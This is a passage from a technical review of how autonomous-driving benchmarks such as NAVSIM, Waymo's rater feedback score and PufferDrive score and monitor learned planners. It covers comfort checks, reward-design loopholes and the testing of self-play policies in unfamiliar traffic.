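Benchmarks also set pass-or-fail limits on the acceleration and jerk of a planned path. Camera-based planners now train directly on scores built from such checks. Earlier ones mostly learned by imitating human drivers, because few simulators can produce realistic images for a car that leaves its recorded path. The NAVSIM benchmark avoids this problem by giving the planner real images from one moment and having it commit to a path for the next four seconds. A program can then score the path without generating new images.

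### How the NAVSIM score is built

*NAVSIM* (2024) describes the original version. A simulated car follows the planned path while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The program then computes the PDM Score (PDMS), named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that uses the same scoring function to choose its own paths:

PDMS = NC · DAC · (5 · EP + 5 · TTC + 2 · C) / 12.

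NC stands for no collisions, DAC for staying in the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. Colliding or leaving the drivable area multiplies the whole score by zero, whereas a comfort failure only lowers an average.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, present the second version of the benchmark, which uses the Extended PDM Score (EPDMS). *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives its weights, and *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) describes the added parts:

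EPDMS = NC · DAC · DDC · TLC · (5 · EP + 5 · TTC + 2 · LK + 2 · HC + 2 · EC) / 16.

| Part | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions (NC) | 0 for an at-fault collision with a road user, 0.5 for hitting a static object | multiplies |
| Drivable area (DAC) | 0 for leaving it | multiplies |
| Driving direction (DDC) | 0.5 or 0 for driving in an oncoming lane, depending on the distance | multiplies |
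| Traffic lights (TLC) | 0 for running a red light | multiplies |
| Progress (EP) | share of the progress that the rule-based planner could make safely | weight 5 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 0 if it ever falls below a threshold | weight 5 |
| Lane keeping (LK) | 0 for staying too far from the lane centre for too long | weight 2 |
| History comfort (HC) | 0 or 1 | weight 2 |
| Extended comfort (EC) | 0 or 1 | weight 2 |

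*CodeWAM* (2026) explains that the extended score also ignores an eligible penalty if the recorded human driver would have received a zero for the same part of the score. An emergency stop can therefore keep its comfort points if the human braked just as hard. *DriveFuture* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the program lacked a correction to this rule, so published scores come from two versions.

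### History comfort and extended comfort

The original comfort check hardly distinguished between planners. Every planner passed it in at least 99.8% of NAVSIM's test scenes, including one that just held its speed and direction. *NAVSIM* concludes that planners learn smooth motion naturally by imitating people.

NAVSIM's comfort check covers only one plan, but a car on the road keeps making new ones. If one plan bears left and the next bears right, the car weaves, even though each plan is smooth. In *Hydra-MDP++*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a planner on the parts of the NAVSIM score and noticed that its successive plans could be inconsistent in this way. They introduced a metric called extended comfort to detect the problem.

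The history comfort check joins the new plan to the car's recorded past motion and tests both together, so a plan that starts with a jolt fails. For this kind of check, *WPT* (2025) lists the same acceleration and jerk limits that CaRL used in nuPlan.

Extended comfort compares the plan with the one made from the previous observation. For acceleration, the difference is

d = √( average of (a_new − a_previous)² over the steps of the plan ).

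The program also computes d for jerk, turning speed and turning acceleration. In *Hydra-MDP++*, the plan fails if d exceeds any of several limits, including 0.7 metres per second squared for acceleration and 0.5 metres per second cubed for jerk.

Suppose the previous plan was to hold a steady speed, and the new one brakes at 1 metre per second squared throughout. The braking is gentle, but d is 1, so the plan fails, even if a pedestrian stepped into the road between the two observations. The check therefore measures consistency between plans, which matters for comfort but is not the same as comfort. This also explains why Rowe and colleagues' self-play planner matched its imitation counterpart on history comfort but scored far lower on extended comfort. Its individual plans were about as smooth, but they changed more from one moment to the next.

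### What a comfort failure costs

Suppose a path makes 90% of the possible progress and passes every other check. Its extended score is

(4.5 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.969, or 96.9 points.

Failing one comfort check lowers the score to 84.4, and failing both lowers it to 71.9. Hitting a road user lowers it to zero. A collision therefore lowers the score nearly eight times as much as one comfort failure, but only about four times as much as two.

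This ratio matters when the planner can't tell from the images whether a collision is coming. Suppose it can brake hard, which avoids the collision but fails both comfort checks, or continue smoothly with a collision risk of p. Continuing has the higher expected score if

96.9 · (1 − p) > 71.9,

which holds for any risk below about 26%. If braking fails only one check, the limit is about 13%. Few passengers would accept such odds for a smoother ride. The rule that forgives human failures helps only if the recorded driver also braked hard, and some training rewards leave it out.

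### Distance and score as rewards in HAD

*HAD* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards for a planner that first chooses two rough paths and then makes 25 variants of each, slightly longer, shorter or rotated. Reinforcement learning trains the planner's preferences among these variants. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each variant's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It looks up scores computed in advance for the most similar of 8,192 reference paths, which cuts training time from 64.4 hours to 13.6.

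| Reward | No collision | In drivable area | History comfort | Extended comfort | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the human path | 92.0 | 91.2 | 41.3 | 3.9 | 62.6 |
| Benchmark score | 97.9 | 96.7 | 98.2 | 84.5 | 87.8 |
| Distance and benchmark score | 97.9 | 96.2 | 98.3 | 80.8 | 86.9 |
| Parts of the score, rewarded separately | 98.2 | 97.3 | 98.3 | 86.2 | 88.6 |

Yao and colleagues argue that a single combined score is too coarse to guide training and can lead to reward hacking. Because the score multiplies its parts, if all 25 variants leave the road, they all score zero, and the combined reward doesn't favor the smoother ones. With separate rewards, the planner could still learn which variants are smoother.

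The collapse under the distance reward probably has other causes. The reward compares positions, while comfort depends on how quickly the motion changes. A path that weaves 10 centimetres to either side of the human path once a second gets a nearly perfect distance score, but it requires a peak lateral acceleration of about 4 metres per second squared and a jerk of about 25 metres per second cubed, three times the overall jerk limit in *WPT*. *DriveMLP*'s distance reward, which trained a much better planner, also compared speeds and was applied as the car kept driving, so earlier errors affected what happened later.

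Dividing by the standard deviation may make this worse. If all 25 variants lie within a few centimetres of one another, the division scales their differences to the same size as differences of several metres. The planner then learns strong preferences between equally good paths. Under the benchmark score, such paths often tie, so the planner learns no preference between them.

Distance from the human path can work as a training signal in some forms. When Yao and colleagues trained the planner only to imitate that path, without reinforcement learning, it scored 86.7. Training it to also predict the components of the benchmark score raised this to 87.3. Reinforcement learning on the combined score added only about half a point, and separating the components added another 0.8.

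Confirming these small differences requires repeated runs. In *NAVSIM*, the original score varied across three training runs of one planner with a standard deviation of 0.56 points. The drop from 87.8 to 86.9 after adding distance could therefore be chance. If it is real, extended comfort accounts for about half of it, since a 3.7-point difference at a weight of 2/16 contributes 0.46 points. Only the drop to 62.6 is far too large to be chance.

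### Safety, progress and comfort in ZTRS

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, removed imitation altogether. Their planner, ZTRS, chooses from a fixed list of 16,384 paths, which they obtained by grouping recorded drives. In each training scene, a program scores every path on the list. Training can then raise the expected score directly,

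Σ π(a) · score(a), summed over all paths a,

where π(a) is the probability of choosing path a. An untrained planner therefore doesn't need to find good paths by luck.

Scoring a path in isolation barely measures whether it agrees with the previous plan. Li, Chang and colleagues therefore subtract another 0.2 from the reward when a path breaks the extended comfort limits, which is more than the 0.125 (2/16) that the benchmark deducts for such a failure. They then tested what each group of rewards contributes.

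| Rewards used | No collision | Progress | History comfort | Extended comfort | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 98.6 | 63.3 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 83.8 | 96.0 | 49.8 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 84.1 | 98.2 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

Adding progress to the reward improved comfort considerably, although the reward did not yet include either comfort check. One explanation is that a planner rewarded only for safety often brakes to a stop, and a sudden stop fails a comfort check. The progress reward favours paths that keep the car moving at about its current speed.

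Adding comfort raised the total by 2.9 points but slightly lowered the collision score, from 98.4 to 97.8, and the time-to-collision score, from 97.8 to 97.0. Differences this small could come from randomness in training, but they are consistent with a trade-off between comfort and collision risk.

In a second comparison, adding the extra penalty raised the share of scenes in which ZTRS passed the extended comfort check from 53.8% to 77.2%, but progress fell from 89.3 to 84.1. A version of the planner that imitated human paths scored 80.5 for extended comfort. On ordinary scenes, it also scored higher overall than ZTRS, 86.2 compared with 85.3, even though the reward for ZTRS was built from the benchmark score.

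Many of the 16,384 paths score about equally well in a given scene, which may explain the inconsistency. The unmodified reward does not favour choosing similar paths from one moment to the next, so small changes in the images can change which path the planner chooses. Human drivers tend to carry on with what they are doing, and a planner that imitates them learns some of this consistency.

### Waymo's rater feedback score

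NAVSIM's formula, PDMS, doesn't suit every situation. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a flock of birds, for which time to collision is hard to define. They add that a car may reasonably drive partly off the road to avoid an emergency, which PDMS would penalise heavily. Their Waymo dataset contains 4,021 recordings of rare situations, and its score uses human ratings of possible paths. The Waymo realism score, by contrast, compares simulated driving with recordings.

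A model generates up to 64 paths for the critical moment of each recording. Trained raters choose three from a small selection of these paths. The three must represent different decisions, and at least one must be good. Each path starts with 10 points. The raters subtract 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, and they may subtract more if a path has several problems.

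The program compares a planner's path with the rated ones at two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. Around each rated path it draws a box. At 5 seconds and speeds of at least 11 metres per second, the box extends 7.2 metres forwards and backwards and 1.8 metres to either side. At lower speeds it shrinks to as little as half that size. Let m be the planner's error divided by the size of the box, in whichever direction this ratio is larger. The match with one rated path is then worth

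rating · 0.1^max(m − 1, 0).

A path inside the box gets the full rating. If the path is 9 metres too far ahead, m is 1.25 and it gets 56% of the rating. The program takes the best match among the three rated paths, averages the scores at the two moments and raises any result below 4 to 4.

Among 19 planners submitted to Waymo's leaderboard, the rater feedback score correlated only weakly with distance from the recorded path. Two of them, Poutine and AutoVLA, used similar language models and the same reinforcement learning method. Poutine, whose reward was the rater feedback score, scored 7.99 on it, and AutoVLA, whose reward was based on that distance, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute Poutine's greater benefit from reinforcement learning mainly to the reward. But the planners also differed in their training data and prompts, and training on the test score gives a planner an advantage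 on that test.

A later experiment weakens this explanation. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) retrained AutoVLA and other planners on the same Waymo data, with the rater feedback score as the reward. AutoVLA's score rose only from 6.74 to 6.79. Switching to the right reward was not enough, perhaps because the planner proposed too few distinct manoeuvres for training to select among.

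### Two loopholes and a changed reward

Lu, Huang and colleagues also built a planner, DIAL, which proposes two paths for each of eight manoeuvres, such as braking or changing lanes. Before training it on the rater feedback score, they identified two ways a planner could exploit the score.

The first loophole is that the benchmark scores the path only at certain moments. A path can swerve 2 metres to the side at 4 seconds and still get the full rating if it is back inside the box at 5 seconds. Lu, Huang and colleagues therefore score the path at every full second from 1 to 5.

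The second is the maximum over the rated paths. Since one good match is enough, a planner can learn whichever highly rated path is easiest to match in each training scene, without learning why people prefer it. The new reward replaces the maximum with a weighted sum of the matches, in which a path with rating y has the weight

exp(τy) / (sum of exp(τy) over the rated paths).

The weights depend only on the ratings, so the planner can't change them by moving closer to one path. If the ratings are 10, 7 and 4 and τ is 0.3, the weights are 0.64, 0.26 and 0.11. A planner that matches only the best path then earns about 6.4 points, and one that matches only the second earns 1.8. Under the maximum, they would earn 10 and 7. The new reward separates good paths from mediocre ones more sharply. However, matching the worst path still earns 0.4 points, so where boxes overlap, the planner gains a little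 by also staying close to a bad path.

Lu, Huang and colleagues trained on 338 of the rated recordings and tested on the other 100, always with Waymo's unchanged score.

| Training reward | Best score on the 100 test recordings |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 7.70 |
| Unchanged score | 7.990 |
| Scoring every second | 7.965 |
| Weighted sum, τ = 1 | 8.147 |
| Both changes, τ = 1 | 8.130 |
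| Both changes, τ = 0.3 | 8.211 |
| Every second, all rated paths weighted equally | 7.834 |

Replacing the maximum accounts for most of the improvement. Scoring every second had no measurable benefit, but this test could hardly have detected one, because the unchanged score leaves out the path at 1, 2 and 4 seconds. A planner that stops swerving at those times does not score higher. Testing whether the change worked would require measuring the motion between the scored moments, for example its jerk.

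The score of 8.211 is probably somewhat too high. Lu, Huang and colleagues chose the best training checkpoint using the same 100 recordings that produced the score, and picking the best of several noisy results favours lucky ones. DIAL slightly outscores the recorded human drives, which score 8.13, but this is weak evidence that it drives better than people, given the generous boxes and the unscored seconds.

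### What a rising score shows

A planner trained on a score can raise it by driving better, by overfitting to the training scenes, or by exploiting a gap in the score. Testing on new scenes detects overfitting. DIAL's score rose by 1.26 points over all 438 recordings but by only 0.52 on the test recordings. This implies a rise of about 1.5 on the training recordings, so only about a third of the improvement carried over. In another version, trained on one predicted manoeuvre per scene, the training score kept rising while the test score fell.

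Testing on new scenes does not reveal gaps in the score, because the same gaps exist in every scene. The original NAVSIM comfort check would have passed a weaving planner no matter how many scenes were tested. The problem became visible only with a new measure, extended comfort.

A score that predicts good driving may also stop doing so once planners train on it. *NAVSIM* compared 151 planners and found that PDMS predicted results in continuous simulation better than distance-based measures did. Cao and colleagues added synthetic images of places the car might reach, which raised the explained share of variation between planners from 70% to 80%. But 114 of the 151 planners in the first comparison had learned from recorded driving rather than from PDMS, so the correlation may not hold for a policy that maximises the score, as with average speed at the motorway merge.

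The most demanding test so far is HUGSIM, the photorealistic simulator, where the car has to deal with the results of its own plans. ZTRS scored 32.9 there without having trained on it, against 28.2 for a similar planner trained on human driving. Li, Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that ZTRS is not merely hacking its reward. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, which uses only the public scenarios, ZTRS leads by only 28.9 to 28.6.

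HUGSIM's score is also not fully independent of the NAVSIM score. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a combination of collisions, drivable area, time to collision and comfort, all of which NAVSIM also includes. HUGSIM tests whether driving skill transfers to new images and longer drives, but a faulty definition of comfort could go undetected in both benchmarks. The camera-only version of HAD scored 30.8 on HUGSIM, ahead of ZTRS overall but behind it on the medium and hard scenarios. Yao and colleagues compared their four rewards only by EPDMS, so it remains open whether separate rewards also improve continuous driving.

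Even rankings on the same benchmark may be unreliable. HAD scores 88.6, which is 2.3 points above EvaDrive, the best earlier planner in HAD's table. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points out that multiplying the averaged parts of PDMS does not recover the total, because the program combines the parts scene by scene. EPDMS has the same structure, so multiplying its averaged parts is only a rough check, but it gives 87.7 for HAD and 88.3 for EvaDrive. This reversed order suggests that the two totals may come from different versions of the scoring program.

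The two benchmarks have different gaps, so each could be used to check the other. NAVSIM's program simulates the whole path, so it would detect a swerve between Waymo's scored moments. Waymo's raters can approve a path that partly leaves the road to avoid an accident, which NAVSIM would score as zero. A planner trained on one score and tested on the other would have much less opportunity to benefit from the faults of either.

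## Watching the reward terms during training

Benchmarks usually test finished planners, but some of the faults described earlier appeared during training. After about 2 million training steps, one retrained Roach policy was waiting at a green light. A designer who watches the right measurements can catch such a fault early and correct the reward.

PufferDrive, the open-source simulator behind the Tartu policies and the adaptive grid, provides many of these measurements. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a speed of 300,000 steps per second on one graphics processor, enough to train cars on 10,000 Waymo scenes in about 15 minutes. This speed makes it practical for designers to repeat a run with different weights. The *PufferDrive* documentation from Emerge Lab, the New York University group that leads the project, describes a command that starts a separate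 run for each value in a list.

### What a PufferDrive run records

The documentation and Vinitsky (2026), in *WIP*, a proposed change to the logging code, show what a run can record.

| Group | Quantities | When |
|---|---|---|
| Return | total return, and a separate sum for each of twelve reward terms | throughout training |
| Outcomes | collisions, leaving the road, red-light violations, goals reached, clean drives that reach no waypoint | throughout training |
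| Driving style | comfort violations, speed, lane position and direction | throughout training |
| Distance from people | average distance from the recorded path | throughout training |
| Stricter outcomes | at-fault collisions, time to collision, wrong-way driving, speeding | in evaluation runs |
| Realism | PufferDrive's version of the Waymo realism score | at intervals, every 500 training rounds in the documentation's example |
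| Human replay | results for one car among replayed road users | at the same intervals, if switched on |

The log records the sum of each reward term with its weight applied. For comfort, it also records an unweighted count of violations per step, so a designer can tell whether a change in the comfort sum comes from smoother driving or from a change in the weight.

### When the measurements are wrong

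A code comment in Vinitsky's change describes a success score that was always zero. The score required a car to reach four goals, but the settings gave each car only three.

The change also corrects a bias in the averages. The old log averaged the results of all finished drives, so a car that finished more drives counted for more. Suppose one car crashes in each of ten short drives while another completes a single long drive without a crash. The old log shows a collision rate of 10/11, or 91%. Averaging each car's results first gives 50%. A later step in the same proposal smooths each car's results over its recent drives, with a weight of 5% on the newest. After a sudden change in driving, the smoothed average then takes about 14 drives per car to move halfway to its new value.

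The return can rise for reasons unrelated to traffic. By default, when a car reaches its goal, it goes back to its starting point, all other cars disappear, and it earns 0.25 points if it reaches the goal again. An episode lasts 91 steps, so a car that takes 50 steps to reach its goal arrives only once and earns 1 point, while a car that takes 45 can arrive twice and earn 1.25. The success score doesn't count the second arrival.

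To count as successful, a car must avoid collisions and reach at least 50% of its goals when there are two, but at least 80% when there are three. A collision-free car that reaches one of two goals is therefore successful, but one that reaches two of three is not. Adding a goal can lower the score even if the driving doesn't change.

Realism scores need checking too. Cornelisse's *Fixes* (2026) corrected three errors in PufferDrive's version of the Waymo score. One error was converting log-probabilities to probabilities before averaging instead of afterwards. If the recorded speed has a probability of 0.9 at half the steps and 0.1 at the other half, the correct result is 0.3, but converting first gives 0.5.

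The documentation's example of testing during training always uses the first 20 scenes of the training set. This makes successive checkpoints easy to compare, but it cannot reveal overfitting, because the policy may have trained on those scenes. Testing 100 scenes takes less than a minute, so a designer can easily use a larger set of scenes that the policy hasn't trained on.

### Single manoeuvres in PufferDrive-Editor

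Averages also hide brief, violent manoeuvres. Suppose one drive in a hundred contains a harsh swerve that lasts half a second, or 5 of 91 steps. The comfort log then shows violations in only 0.055% of all steps.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues built PufferDrive-Editor to inspect such moments. It runs in a web browser and loads the simulator's maps and scenes. A designer can narrow a road with parked cars or add vehicles with chosen speeds and paths, then watch how a policy drives. Emerge Lab has a separate editor for changing recorded scenes.

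A dashboard below the map plots the car's longitudinal and lateral acceleration and jerk at every step against the limits of a comfort profile. It marks violations in red, so the designer can see whether the car exceeded an acceleration or jerk limit. The plot shows the car's actual motion rather than the policy's commands.

The editor can also replay two policies side by side with synchronised timelines, or draw both on one map. These replays show where a policy breaks the comfort limits. If it breaks them only right before sharp turns and collisions, it may be reacting too late. A higher jerk weight could then make the reaction weaker without making it earlier.

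For their overall comfort figures, Rothenhäusler and colleagues count only steps before a car arrives or the simulator removes it. Otherwise, a car could improve its figure by finishing early. A car with 20 violations in a 40-step drive has a rate of 50%, but dividing by the full 91 steps would give 22%.

Staged scenes test only hazards the designer has thought of. To find others, the designer can sort ordinary test drives by their highest jerk and inspect the worst ones in the editor.

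### A monitoring procedure

The following procedure combines these tools with lessons from the earlier cases. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

The designer should log every reward term with and without its weight. An invented example shows why. Cars earn 10 points for completing a 1 km route, or a proportional share for completing part of it. They lose 20 points for a collision and 0.1 points for each unit of discomfort.

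| Invented numbers, average per drive | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route completed | 90% | 80% | 65% | 45% |
| Drives with a collision | 5% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Units of discomfort | 108 | 96 | 78 | 54 |
| Progress points | 9.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Collision points | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Comfort points | −10.8 | −9.6 | −7.8 | −5.4 |
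| **Total return** | **−2.8** | **−2.4** | **−1.9** | **−1.3** |
| Discomfort per km driven | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The return rises at every checkpoint, but by the end the cars cover only half the distance they did at first. Total discomfort also halves, so discomfort per kilometre is unchanged. Collisions fall, but the rate per 100 km drops only from 5.6 to 4.4.

After weighting, a kilometre of driving earns 10 points for progress but loses 12 for discomfort, so the policy can raise its return by driving less. Between the first and last checkpoints, the comfort term rises by 5.4 points and the progress term falls by 4.5. If training continues in this direction, the cars will stop moving. Ignoring collisions, driving would raise the return only if the comfort weight were below about 0.083 or the cars learned to drive more smoothly.

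Dividing discomfort by distance exposes the problem, but dividing it by time would not, because a car that stands still for half the drive halves its violations per step. PufferDrive's count of clean drives that reach no waypoint would detect cars that never set off, but not cars that stop after the first waypoint, so a designer should also watch the share of goals reached or of the route completed.

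The designer should plot outcome measures such as arrivals, collisions and travel time on their own charts, and use them rather than the shaped return to choose checkpoints. When the reward weights change during training, as in *CORAL*, these measures stay comparable but the return does not. If each car has its own randomly drawn weights, the designer can also count events by weight, as Sisask and colleagues did.

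PufferDrive measures how far a policy is from human behaviour by its distance from recorded paths and its realism score. A run with a reference policy can add KL and entropy curves. Plotting the parts of the realism score separately helps show changes that barely affect the total. The motion part, which covers speed and acceleration, makes up only a fifth of the total, so a drop of 0.1 there lowers the overall score by just 0.02. In the documentation's comparison on 229 scenes, a self-play policy scored 0.675 overall, an imitation model 0.782 and the recordings 0.818. For motion alone, the scores were 0.28, 0.52 and 0.61.

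A growing distance from human driving is a reason to look at replays, but it does not prove a fault, because the distance also grows when a car waits longer for a pedestrian than the recorded driver did. In PufferDrive, the designer can also control one car with the keyboard and see how the others respond.

Measuring rare failures takes many test drives. If a policy collides in 2% of drives, a test of 20 drives will have no collisions about two times out of three. A test of 1,000 drives will have about 20, give or take 4. Anomaly detectors like those for the motorway merge cannot replace these counts, because some of them did little better than chance on the blocked ramp.

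Separate results for each manoeuvre also help, because the overall collision rate can hide a large change in a rare manoeuvre. If lane changes make up 5% of the scenes and their collision rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the overall rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. Vinitsky's *Pragnay/driving behaviours eval* (2026), a draft addition to PufferDrive, uses checkpoints saved during training to run separate human-replay tests for behaviours such as lane changes.

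Finally, the designer should test saved checkpoints in traffic that the policy has not trained with.

### A hundred billion steps of self-play

The checkpoint experiment in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (May 2026) shows why this last test matters. Researchers at the University of Freiburg, Bosch and other institutions used self-play in PufferDrive to train two policies with identical networks but different rewards. Each trained for up to 100 billion steps, or about 317 years of driving, in around 20 hours on eight graphics processors.

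The simple reward covers only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. The complex reward adds most of GIGAFLOW's other terms, including comfort, lane direction, lane position and speed, with fixed weights. It also penalises collisions more heavily, deducting 4 points for one at 10 metres per second instead of 1.5.

The researchers tested checkpoints from throughout training on 1,000 Waymo scenes, chosen for crossing paths, close encounters and dense traffic. In each scene, the policy drove one car, and either self-play policies or IDM controlled the others.

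With the simple reward, the at-fault collision rate was close to zero in self-play traffic at every checkpoint. In IDM traffic, it was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve, even after 100 billion steps. The complex reward produced the same pattern, with a larger gap between the two kinds of traffic.

Poor driving by the IDM cars is unlikely to explain this difference, because the test does not usually count rear-end collisions caused by other cars against the policy.

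More likely, the policies learned to rely on conventions that only their copies follow, as the Tartu cars did with right of way. A policy that relies on other cars moving aside may react too late when an IDM car doesn't.

The paper does not explain why the gap is larger under the complex reward. The comfort penalty for a short, hard stop is much smaller than the collision penalty, so it does not make crashing worthwhile. Perhaps the extra terms make the training traffic more uniform. If all cars keep to their lanes and brake gently, the policy gets less practice with cars that don't. Testing each policy in traffic driven by the other would help check this.

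Charts based only on self-play cannot show this failure, because the encounters that cause it do not occur in training. As long as copies of the policy drive all the cars, the return can rise and the collision rate can stay near zero. Longer training makes the policy better at driving among its copies, which the designer may mistake for general driving skill. Plotting more reward terms does not help, because they are all measured on the same drives.

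Designers can run the test at every checkpoint. A thousand scenes, each with 32 cars and 91 steps, come to about 3 million steps, which take roughly ten seconds at PufferDrive's training speed. Designers should compare the collision rates as well as the ratio between them. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, the unanchored policy collided in 1.0% of self-play drives and 2.7% of human-replay drives. With an anchor trained on 30 minutes of driving, the rates were 0.2% and 2.0%. Both rates fell, but the ratio of the human-replay rate to the self-play rate rose from under three to ten.

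### More kinds of traffic and a hybrid planner

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* proposes BehaviorBench, a wider set of test traffic. Besides IDM cars and self-play policies, it includes replayed human drivers, an imitation model, and cars driven by one policy trained with random reward weights. Depending on the weights, these cars drive aggressively, normally, cautiously or in a mixture of the three styles.

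The paper also combines self-play with the rule-based planner PDM. At each step, PDM proposes 15 paths that follow the lane at different speeds and scores them for safety, progress and comfort. If every path scores zero, the combined planner switches to the self-play policy trained on the simple reward. It simulates that policy's most probable actions for one second and picks the one with the best benchmark score.

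A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, half the score depends on following the lane's direction, 30% on staying near its centre and 20% on comfort. The table gives the average scores, out of 100, in the 1,000 difficult scenes.

| Other road users | Self-play policy | PDM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 29.1 | 59.4 |
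| IDM | 46.7 | 24.0 | 48.5 |
| Replayed human drivers | 38.8 | 20.6 | 41.7 |
| Imitation model | 48.5 | 30.4 | 54.1 |
| Mixture of three styles | 51.5 | 24.6 | 56.7 |

The hybrid does better in unfamiliar traffic, but its score still drops by 10.9 points between self-play and IDM traffic, compared with 12.8 for the self-play policy alone. Some of its advantage may also come from choosing actions with the same formula the benchmark uses. The hybrid improves most clearly in comfort, scoring 92 on nuPlan's comfort measure, compared with 39 for the self-play policy and 95 for PDM.

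The paper also describes GIGAFLOW's random reward weights as a highly effective but demanding remedy. The checkpoint experiment covers only policies with fixed weights, so it does not show how much of the gap random weights would close.

Designers can also add IDM or replayed cars to the training traffic, which BehaviorBench supports. If they add IDM cars, a low collision rate in IDM traffic no longer shows that the policy copes with unfamiliar drivers, so they need to keep at least one other kind of traffic only for testing.

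BehaviorBench does not yet include traffic lights or stop signs, so it could not have caught the Tartu policy driving around a red light through the oncoming lane.
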